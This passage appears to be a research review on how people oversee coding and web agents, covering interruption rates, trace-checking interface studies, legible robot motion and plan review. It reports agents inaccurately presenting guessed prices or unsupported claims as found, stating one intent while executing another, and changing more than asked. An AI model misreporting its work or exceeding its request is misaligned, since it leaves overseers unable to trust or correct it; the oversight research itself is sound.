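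This doesn't contradict Anthropic's finding, because Baumann and colleagues did not sort users by experience, and new projects kept joining. Their records show that users can interrupt an agent without watching it work. In 14.7% of interrupted runs, the agent's last action was to present a finished plan, which makes up only 0.1% of its actions overall. Some of these interruptions may be users rejecting the plan. This is a good time to correct a misunderstanding, since the agent has not yet changed any code, but it only requires the user to read the plan, not to watch the agent work.

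Users corrected the agent far more often after a run than during it. About 46% of their prompts pushed back on what the agent had just done, roughly ten times the interruption rate. Pushback includes corrections, rejections and reports that something didn't work, but also changes of mind. A language model classified the prompts, and it matched human labels on whether a prompt was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the gap is large. A correction after the run is soon enough for most coding errors, but too late for a deleted database.

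Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code, so they had not stopped paying attention, but they may have checked the code less thoroughly. They kept 65% of the agent's lines, compared with 56% when people and agents wrote the code together. Baumann and colleagues say this could mean better code or less scrutiny. The code written almost entirely by agents also had about three times as many new security-scanner warnings per line, which fits less scrutiny. However, two of the scanner's rules produced nearly half of all warnings in the data, so the difference may partly reflect the kinds of projects involved.

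Better agents also give users less to correct. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. *SWE-Together* (2026), which tests agents with simulated users, found that more capable agents needed fewer corrections. A fall in interventions can therefore mean that users have become less attentive or that the agent makes fewer mistakes.

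Automatic approval also became harder to interpret after Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026. A user who no longer approves each action may not have chosen to stop, and auto mode's classifier blocks some actions that a watchful user might have interrupted.

### What experienced developers say they do

Usage records show when someone stopped an agent, but not how they were supervising it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu) reports interviews with 17 developers about how they supervise agents. All of them used agents at least weekly, 12 of them daily, and most had programmed for seven years or more. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. Twelve participants worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company, so its practices may have shaped the results.

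The researchers identified four forms of oversight, two of which happen before the agent starts work. Developers set controls, such as a list of things the agent must never delete or a file of standing instructions. They also planned with the agent, going back and forth over a design, splitting the work into small pieces, or writing the most important lines themselves.

Most participants never deliberately checked the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed it. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because participants assigned small tasks, which the agent finished quickly. Some relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. This complicates Anthropic's list of reasons, because a user who interrupts a slow agent may have correctly guessed that it has gone wrong. One participant found that an agent rarely got back on track after being redirected,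 so they would stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

Participants talked most about reviewing the agent's work afterwards, and how carefully they did so depended on the project. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Each request for a fix meant another review, because the agent might have changed something else too.

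To save time, participants used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. One checked the plan and the result but ignored the steps in between.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, explanations and code for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves. One felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers, although two agents can make the same mistake.

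Watching the agent seemed more common a year later. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They usually intervened because it had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% had intervened over a risky or destructive command. Such commands may be less common than misunderstandings, but developers also have less time to react to them.

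Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give agents more freedom are more careful in other ways, as we would expect if experienced users replace approval with other kinds of checking. These developers approved actions without close review more often, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. But the comparison did not cover watching agents as they work, so the developers may have compensated that way.

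Developers could watch less if agents stopped at the right moments, although an agent will not ask about a mistake it has no doubts about. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 preferred check-ins at important milestones. In Anthropic's study, Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, while Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with agents asking questions in only about 3% of runs.

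### Experience with agents and skill in the task

A user can be experienced with agents but know little about the task they have delegated. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined task skill in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude read each session and rated how well the user understood that particular task. By this measure, a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner, while an accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce is an expert.

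Skilled users also delegated more. The agent took about 5 actions per prompt from a novice and about 12 per prompt from an expert. Much of this gap came from differences in the work and in who was doing it. After adjusting for these, actions per prompt rose by 9% with each of the four steps from novice to expert, or about 40% in total.

Experts' sessions also went better. Claude found firm evidence of success, such as passing tests, in 15% of novices' sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or above. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices' and 15% of experts' met that standard. "Trouble" meant something visible, such as an error message, a failed test or a frustrated user. The figures therefore show that skilled users recover better from visible problems, but they don't show whether those users notice more silent defects. Code with a silent defect could count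 as a success if it passed the tests.

Using the expertise rating to predict who catches mistakes is also circular, because Claude based the rating partly on whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. Users who caught Claude's mistakes were therefore more likely to be rated highly.

The planted-defect experiment avoids this problem. In it, repairs were correlated with skill in Python, but not detectably with how often participants delegated to agents. However, Kaufman and colleagues found no benefit from programming skill. So there is some evidence that task skill helps people catch errors, but little evidence that experience with agents does. There is much stronger evidence that experienced users delegate more.

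Experience with agents could still help users catch mistakes. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants had learned what the agent usually got wrong and what it nearly always got right, which helps in deciding what to check. But people learn this mainly from mistakes they discover, so experience helps least with silent defects.

Experience can also encourage people to take on work they are less able to check. Another participant released a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they were not qualified to judge Go code.

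## People checking the record of a finished web task

A programmer can test an agent's code by running it, but when someone asks a web agent how much a museum membership would save, they get a figure and a trace, and the surest way to check the figure is to repeat the search. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors in this situation. All three used Magentic-UI, an open-source web agent from Microsoft. Each had 12 participants, employees of a large technology firm who were already familiar with AI agents.

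The second and third studies used runs by GPT-4o and GPT-5, which are now old, but newer models still make plenty of mistakes on everyday web tasks. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 combinations of agent and model on 77 tasks such as choosing a product or planning a trip. The best two, using Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each met the required standard on 54.55% of tasks. Even high-scoring agents lost the most points on research, often because they claimed more than the cited page supported. Such errors look well supported until someone reads the cited page.

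### What the trace shows

In *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), the agent first proposes a plan in plain-language steps, which the user can edit and has to accept. During the run, half of the screen lists each action in words, and the other half shows the agent's browser live. When the agent finishes a step, the list of actions for that step collapses. The user can reopen it and use an icon next to an action to see the matching screenshot. After the agent gives its final answer, the user can go back through the actions or ask follow-up questions.

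Most steps in such a trace don't help with checking the answer. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) went through 96 web-agent runs by hand and marked the steps that someone would need to see to trace or verify the result. The average run had 12.3 steps, of which 3.1 were useful for this. The others included loading a homepage, scrolling, and trying a search that led nowhere. Someone reading from the top wouldn't know in advance which steps were useful.

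### Three tasks at once

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time so the researchers could see how they divided their attention. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser, or try again.

| Task | Attempts that ended wrong |
|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant to the cart | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe website | 5 of 10 |
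| Work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

These figures leave out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems. An attempt could end wrong because the participant overlooked the agent's error or because they saw it and could not get it fixed, so the figures don't measure how often participants missed errors.

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the trace, which reported three items in the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent had not scrolled down to the site's appetizer section, although its heading was visible.

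The aquarium task had the worst results. Participants asked the agent how much a family with two adults and children aged five and two would save over four visits in a year by buying annual passes for the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets. In six runs, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate instead. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the correct answer. The final answer is a single dollar amount, which looks equally plausible whether the ticket price is real or guessed, but a $5 error in one child's ticket price changes the cost of four visits by $20.

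The agent made other choices that few people noticed. The aquarium's prices vary from day to day, and the three participants who realised this wanted to handle it differently, using the average price, the highest price or only weekend prices. The aquarium also has separate prices for Washington state residents, and the agent treated the family as non-residents. Two participants found out, one through a question from Magentic-UI and the other by chance while watching the agent work. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to provide them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues counted the agent's default choices as correct unless the participant had specified something else, so a stricter count could have been worse than 10 in 12.

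Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed off. This saves a lot of reading and works well when the answer is absurd, but participants have no reason to open the trace when the agent has guessed a plausible ticket price. Some had doubts but did not act on them. One participant noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website, which they thought defeated the purpose, but decided to trust it anyway.

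### Three ways to summarise a run

Since the full trace was tiring to read, the researchers designed three shorter versions and tested them in a second study. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the first study. All participants had to imagine returning to a task the agent had finished and decide whether its answer was correct. They could answer yes, no, or not enough information.

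The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The citation summary was a short written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that linked to the relevant screenshots. The specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and then the agent's assumptions. For a museum membership, a requirement might be that the price covers two adults, and an assumption might be that the family will not bring guests. The researchers wrote all the summaries by hand. Participants could still open the full trace.

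| | Flowchart | Citations | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 9 of 23 (39%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| Correct answers misjudged | 1 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Mean time on wrong answers | 427 s | 294 s | 542 s |
| Mean time on all answers | 391 s | 390 s | 525 s |

Participants did best with the specification, but the researchers tested each design on a different set of three tasks. The agent's answer was wrong for two of the three tasks in each set, so one very hard task could have held a design to about 50%, however good the design was. One of the flowchart tasks asked for a link to the version of the dog genome that was most recent in May 2020. One of the specification tasks asked for gyms within five miles of the Mothman Museum in West Virginia, and three of the five gyms the agent listed should not have been included. Nobody knows how participants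 would have done if the researchers had swapped these two tasks.

The scoring also helped some designs more than others. For four of the six wrong answers, "not enough information" counted as recognising the error, because the first author judged it a fair reading of what participants could see. Those four included both wrong answers in the citation condition but only one in each of the other conditions.

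Participants also spent about 27% longer on the specification's wrong answers than on the flowchart's. They consulted the full trace eight times with the specification, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. Several found the specification confusing because it did not show the order of events. This confusion may have helped if it sent them back to the trace. The times include thinking aloud and typing out reasons, so they overstate how long a normal check would take.

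Participants' opinions of the designs varied widely. On average they liked the specification best and the full trace least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which design would be most useful for checking an answer, the full trace came first, because it had the most detail.

### A reasonable process with a wrong result

When participants accepted a wrong answer, their most common reason was that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical", and another that they would have done much the same. Participants also caught some errors by judging the agent's approach. One noticed that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, although the task asked for recommendations from people with kids.

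An outline of the process can show that a step is missing, but is much less likely to show that a step was done badly. A box labelled "find the youth price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or guessed it. The flowchart was nearly all outline, which fits its low score, although the difference in tasks could also explain the score.

Nam, Cho and colleagues (2026) give an example of the same problem in *EVIDENT*. They asked an agent what the health website WebMD says about burnout. The agent sensibly searched the site but found only loosely related pages, such as one on "diabetes burnout". It then answered that WebMD recognises burnout as a real medical condition, a statement that appeared nowhere on the pages it had seen. Someone skimming the steps would see a search on the right website followed by a believable answer.

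Participants also took the presence of evidence as a sign that the answer was right. Some accepted a wrong answer because every criterion they could think of had a screenshot, and some did not open all the screenshots when a point had several. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), an experiment with deliberately flawed chains of reasoning, people's trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion. Those who agreed more detected fewer of the flaws.

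It is harder to say whether seeing the reasoning makes people worse at finding errors or just fails to help. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) had people judge AI answers to difficult maths and science exam questions. Half of the answers were wrong, and the participants mostly could not solve the problems themselves. The study had five groups of 25 people, and the table shows four of the groups.

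| What people saw with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 46% | 40% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 46% | 25% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 42% | 26% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 53% | 32% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a reasoning trace rejected fewer correct answers than people who didn't, and just as many wrong ones. This made them somewhat better at telling the two apart, although Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them. With or without a trace, people caught fewer than half of the wrong answers. Showing them arguments for and against an answer raised that share by 7 percentage points, a small difference given only about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group.

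### The redesigned interface

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the specification and attached it to the full trace. Each requirement now had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot, with the important part highlighted. This was meant to keep the overview short and the details easy to reach.

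Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. This time, the researchers balanced the order and the tasks. They asked participants to spend about five minutes on each answer and let them use the web freely.

| | Ordinary trace | Redesigned interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were right | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
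| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Mean time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Mean confidence after missing a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Mean confidence after accepting a correct answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

People caught 54% of the wrong answers with either interface. The whole difference in accuracy comes from two correct answers that people rejected when using the ordinary trace. The paper reports accuracy as percentages, but the counts can be calculated from its averages.

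The redesigned interface may have helped people catch wrong answers faster. People who caught a wrong answer took 41 seconds less with it, or about 15% less time. The estimated effect was −0.65 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.54 to 0.12, so the data are compatible with anything from a large speedup to a slight slowdown. People took about three and a half minutes to accept a correct answer with either interface.

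More worryingly, people who missed an error were more confident in their judgement with the redesigned interface. They were close to "quite confident", compared with between "somewhat" and "moderately" confident with the ordinary trace. This finding is based on 11 misses with each interface, and the confidence interval for the effect only just excludes zero (0.01 to 1.88).

The confidence ratings also became less useful as a warning of mistakes. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer were 1.4 points more confident when it was correct than when it was wrong, so rechecking the answers they felt unsure about would have given them a reasonable chance of finding their mistakes. With the redesigned interface, people were about equally confident in the correct and wrong answers they accepted.

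The green ticks may be partly to blame. The researchers based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a tick even if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. Software that produced the ticks automatically might also make mistakes. Participants also tended to check what was easy, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text beside it. These checks usually succeed even when the agent has used the wrong page or missed a better source, so they can make a user more confident in a wrong answer.

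Many participants redid the task themselves on the web, which may have hidden a difference between the interfaces and may also have raised the catch rate for both. Several said they would not go to so much trouble in everyday life, especially when little was at stake.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with HANSEL, a system that uses a language model to pick out the web pages an answer depends on. It reopens those pages with the agent's filters and searches in place and highlights the evidence. Fourteen people checked eight answers, four of them wrong, and had to supply the right answer when the agent's was wrong.

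| | Ordinary trace and links | With HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers corrected | 17 of 28 (61%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |
| Correct answers kept | 25 of 28 (89%) | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Mean time to a right answer | 168 s | 130 s |
| Mean confidence (1–7) | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The time saving here was statistically significant, so a well-organised record probably speeds up checking. The difference in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance, but participants' confidence rose by more than a point. Some participants used the highlighted pages as a starting point for their own search. Others only confirmed that the agent had taken the expected steps, without considering whether those steps were right. The language model also left out about one in seven of the pages that human annotators considered relevant, and someone who looks only at the selected pages cannot notice an error on a missing one.

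All of these times start after the run ended, so they do not show whether a clearer trace would help someone stop an agent before it does damage. Checking the record 40 seconds faster does not help if the agent has already sent an email it should not have. The redesigned Magentic-UI interface would also be harder to provide during a run, because the researchers prepared its ticks and highlights by hand from the completed run.

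Most of the tasks in these studies were searches for information, where the user can check the answer before acting on it. But the answer may still go out of date. When Huang and colleagues rescored the same agent outputs 30 days later, the average score had dropped from 69% to 61% because prices and other details on the web pages had changed.

### When the user's idea of a correct answer changes

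The checking studies scored people against a fixed right answer, but users do not always have one in mind. In the first Magentic-UI study, several participants changed the task after seeing what the agent had found. Some added dishes to their order after seeing the menu. Another asked for a table comparing several restaurants after the first restaurant's website caused problems. One noticed that the agent had returned five of the six tuna recipes and decided five was "probably good enough".

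It is hard to say whether that last participant missed an error. They had asked for all the recipes, so the answer was wrong by their original request, but they knew it was incomplete and accepted it. An experiment that recorded only approval would group them with people who never noticed.

The agent's assumptions are similarly hard to check. When pricing the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, Magentic-UI consistently assumed that the user lived in Washington. For the aquarium, where visitors have to tick a box to claim residency, it consistently assumed that the user lived elsewhere. Each assumption is right for some families and wrong for others, so a checker who doesn't know where the family lives can't tell whether it is correct. In the third study, three participants disagreed with some of the agent's assumptions, and some wanted to edit the list and have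 the agent redo the work to match.

When people checking an agent's work change their minds about it, they could also be lowering their standards without noticing. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers grade a language model's outputs and found that grading changed the developers' criteria. The paper calls this "criteria drift". Two developers had required every name the model extracted from a text to be a proper noun. After seeing outputs that broke the rule, both wanted to require this of only most names. They may have realised that the rule was too strict, or they may have been adjusting it to fit the model's outputs.

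Writing down the requirements before the run would make such changes easier to see, but users cannot write down a preference they don't have yet. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of shopping and travel agents with simulated users, includes preferences that form only when the agent mentions something new. For example, a shopper may want running shoes with a carbon-fibre plate only after the agent mentions that some have one. The best model in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, met all of a user's preferences less than 30% of the time, and struggled most with preferences that formed during the conversation and those that turned out to be impossible to meet. Newer models may do better, but asking users at the start still won't reveal preferences that form only after they see the options.

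## Whether readable intent shortens the time to intervene

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who caught a wrong answer did so about 15% faster with the redesigned Magentic-UI interface, but by then the agent had finished. If users could see sooner what a running agent was trying to do, they might stop it before it did any damage. This idea comes from research on robots that work beside people, where a person has to guess what a robot's arm is reaching for while it is still moving.

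### Predictable and legible motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of a robot's movement. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. When two cups stand close together, reaching straight for one is predictable, but for much of the movement the arm could be heading for either. Swinging out to one side is less efficient but makes the goal clear much earlier. The paper's experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict.

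The mathematical model assumes that observers expect a robot to move efficiently. For each possible goal G, it calculates how much of a detour the path so far would be:

detour(G) = cost so far + cheapest cost from here to G − cheapest cost from the start to G

P(G | path so far) ∝ e^(−detour(G)) × P(G)

Here P(G) is how likely the observer thought G was before the robot moved. Suppose the lowest-cost route to either of two cups costs 10. The arm makes a movement that costs 4, after which finishing at the right cup would cost 7 and finishing at the left cup would cost 9. The movement therefore adds 1 to the cost of reaching the right cup and 3 to the cost of reaching the left. An observer who began with even odds should now think the right cup is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the left, which is a probability of 88%.

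A movement's legibility score is the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal, G*, over the course of the movement:

legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger near the start of a motion, because the goal is obvious by the end of any motion. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) had a robot plan movements to be as legible as possible while limiting how far they strayed from what people expect. Novice users found the movements significantly more legible within that limit. Movements that went beyond it confused them and made them less confident about the robot's intent.

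*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether legible motion also helps people act. Eighteen participants filled tea orders with a robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the participant gathered ingredients from bins of the same colour, so they had to know which cup it was fetching. Each participant worked with legible motion, predictable motion, and "functional" motion, which only had to reach the cup without hitting anything. In the main test, the two possible cups stood close together.

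The researchers measured the time from the robot's first movement until participants named the right cup or reached for its ingredients. Legible motion cut this time by 33% compared with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster with it. When the cups stood far apart, legible motion saved no time because a direct reach already made the target clear.

The average time saved over the whole order was smaller and not statistically significant, although 15 of the 18 participants finished sooner, which would be unlikely if the motion made no difference. Some participants guessed the cup early, then hesitated and looked back at the robot to make sure. A user who suspects an agent is about to do something harmful may also want a second look before stopping it.

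### An agent that may archive or delete

Suppose a user has asked an agent to tidy a folder and thinks it equally likely to archive the old files or delete them. Each step the agent takes is twice as likely under its true goal as under the other, so each step doubles the odds in favour of the true goal. To be 90% certain, the user needs odds of 9 to 1, which takes four steps. If each step were nine times as likely under the true goal, one step would be enough.

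| Steps seen | Time at 5 seconds a step | Certainty, 2 to 1 per step | Certainty, 9 to 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 s | 67% | 90% |
| 2 | 10 s | 80% | 99% |
| 3 | 15 s | 89% | over 99% |
| 4 | 20 s | 94% | over 99% |

The clearer steps save the user 15 seconds. If the user needs another 10 seconds to decide and press stop, they can stop the agent after 15 seconds instead of 30. This saves the files if the agent would delete them at 20 seconds. It makes no difference if the deletion comes at 10 seconds, when the user is too late either way, or after an hour, when the user has plenty of time either way.

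An agent could make its goal clearer through the order of its actions, for example by creating the archive folder before sorting the files. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) applies legibility to such sequences, and *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (2025) found that teams worked together more efficiently when their artificial agents could act legibly. Neither result is about a person stopping an agent.

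Unlike the tea robot, a language-model agent can write "I will delete these files". How informative this is to the user depends on how often such statements match what the agent does. If they match nine times out of ten, the statement is 9-to-1 evidence, but if they match only two times in three, it is no better than one of the vague steps.

### Looking, matching and the kind of error

The tea study almost guaranteed that participants would watch the robot, because they could not do their own part without knowing its goal. An agent's user usually has no such reason to watch, and most of the developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* did little monitoring during a run. A clear statement of the goal can still help users even if they look only occasionally. Suppose the agent deletes the files after 40 seconds, and the user glances at the screen once, at a random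 moment in the first minute. The glance has a 33% chance of coming in time if the goal becomes clear after 20 seconds, and a 58% chance if it becomes clear after 5 seconds.

The statement also has to match the action. When a robot reaches for a cup, the movement that shows its intent is part of the action, but an agent can write one thing and do another. *PACT* (2026), which is about agents that operate apps, describes an agent that correctly planned to use the search function on the screen but issued a command to launch an app. Another planned to edit the body of an email but pressed on the subject line. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) lists contradictions between stated intent and executed command among the mistakes such agents make.

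A misleading statement can be worse than none. Suppose the agent writes that it will archive the files but is going to delete them. A user who treats the statement as 9-to-1 evidence is then 90% sure of the wrong goal. If each later step favours deletion by 2 to 1, the user needs seven more steps to become 90% sure of deletion. That takes 40 seconds in all, twice as long as it would with no statement.

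Finally, a statement of intent exposes an error only if the mistake is in the intent. In another example from *PACT*, an agent had to enable location access on a phone where it was already on. The agent misread the switch as off and clicked it, which turned location access off. The statement "Turn on location access" would have matched the user's request and so would not have revealed the error.

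Users of web agents step in both when the agent makes the wrong choice and when it carries out the right choice incorrectly, according to *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026). Some had asked for toothpaste without naming a brand, and realised they had a preference only when they saw what the agent was doing. It would help these users if the agent said early which brand it meant to buy, but not users whose agent had chosen the right product and then clicked the wrong button.

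### Reading a plan before the agent acts

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how 248 people used the plans of an assistant built on GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six simulated everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card or booking flights, and then turned each step into one action. Three of the six initial plans were flawed. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plans, correct individual actions, do both, or do neither. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome.

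The 127 participants who could not edit the plans distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the correct ones, so their trust was unrelated to whether a plan was correct. The figure for flawed plans follows from the paper's group averages.

That comparison is a little unfair because a flawed plan could still work. Without intervention, the assistant still repaid the credit card correctly 78% of the time. The currency-exchange task is a fairer test. Its plan put two transactions into one step, but the assistant took only one action per step, so it always missed one. The tutorial had explained this rule, yet about 84% of the participants who could not edit the plan trusted the plan. Of the 121 who could edit it, only about 14 ended up with both transactions completed.

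Some edits made the results worse. The initial plan for setting alarms was correct, and the assistant succeeded 95% of the time when nobody intervened. When participants could edit the plan but not the actions, the success rate fell to 75%.

Even when the plan had the highest quality rating, the result was wrong in 235 of 717 cases (33%). In almost half of these 235 cases, the assistant chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong, and in almost as many it failed to produce a valid action. For example, the plan for a trip to Japan was correct, but the assistant tended to select an itinerary that did not match the request. Letting participants check each action, without changing the plan, raised the success rate on that task from 6% to 23%. Today's agents would make fewer of these errors, but users still could not find the rest by reading a correct plan.

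The study by He and colleagues had no group that worked without seeing a plan, and it does not report how quickly anyone intervened. The assistant also waited for participants when they could correct its actions. The study shows that people often trust bad plans, but not whether seeing a plan helps them stop an agent sooner. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see. They may read plans more critically than the study's participants did, or they may want something different from what the plans propose.

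In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, participants either answered questions about the plan's unstated assumptions, considered what would happen if a key step changed, did both, or did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental effort, but participants found the questions about changing a step more helpful.

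Such questions suit a plan that is waiting for approval. The draft in this experiment already existed, so nothing got worse while participants thought. If an agent is already running, answering questions uses up the time left to intervene unless the agent pauses.

### Reading the reasoning behind a finished answer

Several recent experiments test how the way an AI's reasoning is displayed affects people's search for errors. All of them time or score people reading finished text. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) showed 125 students ten worked solutions to school maths problems. One group read ordinary text, and the other three used interactive versions, such as a diagram that linked each quantity to the calculation that used it.

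| | Ordinary text | Interactive diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions judged correctly | 73.5% | 85.6% |
| Faulty step identified | 66.1% | 85.2% |
| Mean time per solution | 64.7 s | 57.9 s |

The rise in overall accuracy is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. Someone who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group achieved. The diagram clearly helped people identify the faulty step, which is much harder to guess. The time saving of about seven seconds was not statistically significant, so the diagram may help people find errors without making them much faster.

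More structure does not always help. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026), 50 people compared six ways of presenting a model's reasoning, some with a planted error. The table shows three of the six.

| Presentation | Planted error located | Correct reasoning wrongly flagged | Chosen as favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
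| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |

More participants preferred the plan format than any other, but participants were much worse at locating errors in it than in plain reasoning. The false alarm rates are less certain, since 7.7% and 19.2% would be only 2 and 5 mistakes in 26 judgements. Each participant also saw all six versions of the same problem, so a correct version could have helped them spot the error in a later one.

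Written reasoning can also make people more likely to follow bad advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, people relied more on wrong AI suggestions when these came with a written explanation. Highlighting within the text had no notable effect. People may also fill in gaps themselves, which *Critical or Compliant?* suggests is partly why its participants seldom noticed missing steps. A user could read "move the old files to the archive" and assume the agent will check that the copies are complete before it deletes the originals.

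### Previews and corrections during a run

Previews show the user an action shortly before the agent takes it. *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes a tool for building prototype agents that can display the next step for five seconds before carrying it out, with a button to pause the run. Even a blank five-second pause would give the user more time to react to what they had already seen. An experiment would have to compare a preview with a blank pause of the same length to find out whether the information itself helps.

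Five-second previews also add more than four minutes to a 50-step run, and someone who needs 10 seconds to judge a step would still be too slow unless they paused the agent. Showing the whole plan in advance takes less time. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes an agent that does this and also lists decisions the user may want to make, such as how to handle missing values. Its designers had found that users noticed an earlier agent's unstated decisions only after it had carried them out. The list lets the user see some of those decisions in time, but only the ones the agent recognises it is making.

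*PLOVER* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested mid-run corrections to an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen. The agent keeps its plan visible so that the user can change the remaining steps without losing finished work. Without human help, the agent did not succeed on 26 of 38 difficult tasks. In a second run of those 26, with a person intervening about twice per task on average, it succeeded fully on 17 and partly on another 6.

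This shows that a person can rescue many failing runs, but not that the visible plan was responsible, because the study didn't test the same corrections with the plan hidden. Some tasks might also have succeeded on a second attempt without help. Experts made the corrections, and the analysis measured whether they could repair the run, not how soon they noticed a problem. In an earlier study of a prototype, most of the six users had trouble telling whether the agent was making progress, especially when repeated actions changed little on the screen.

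### An experiment that would measure the effect

None of these experiments isolates the effect of readable intent on how quickly people stop a running agent. The tea study measured live reactions, but participants were cooperating with a robot and had nothing to stop. Zhou et al. started timing readers after the AI had finished. He et al. and Venkatesan et al. let people intervene during a run but did not compare their reaction times with and without a visible plan.

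A suitable experiment would show everyone the same agent runs at the same speed and change only the text beside the actions. One group would see the actions alone, another would also see a short, accurate statement of what the agent was about to do, and a third would see uninformative text of the same length instead. The runs would contain errors planted at known moments. In some runs the agent would pursue the wrong goal, such as deleting files it should archive, while in others it would state the right goal but carry it out wrongly. If readable intent works as the robot studies suggest, it should help people stop the agent sooner when the goal is wrong but make little difference when only the execution is wrong.

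Some participants should have their own work to do while the agent runs, since the benefit of readable intent may vanish when they aren't watching. Another group should see statements of intent that occasionally contradict the agent's action, to measure how much a misleading statement delays people. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of agents on manipulative websites, uses a "watch mode" in which people observe an agent and can approve or veto its actions. A similar setup could record the time from the first visible sign of an error to when the person stops the run. It would also need correct runs, because a display that makes people nervous would lead them to stop bad runs sooner but also to stop good runs more often.

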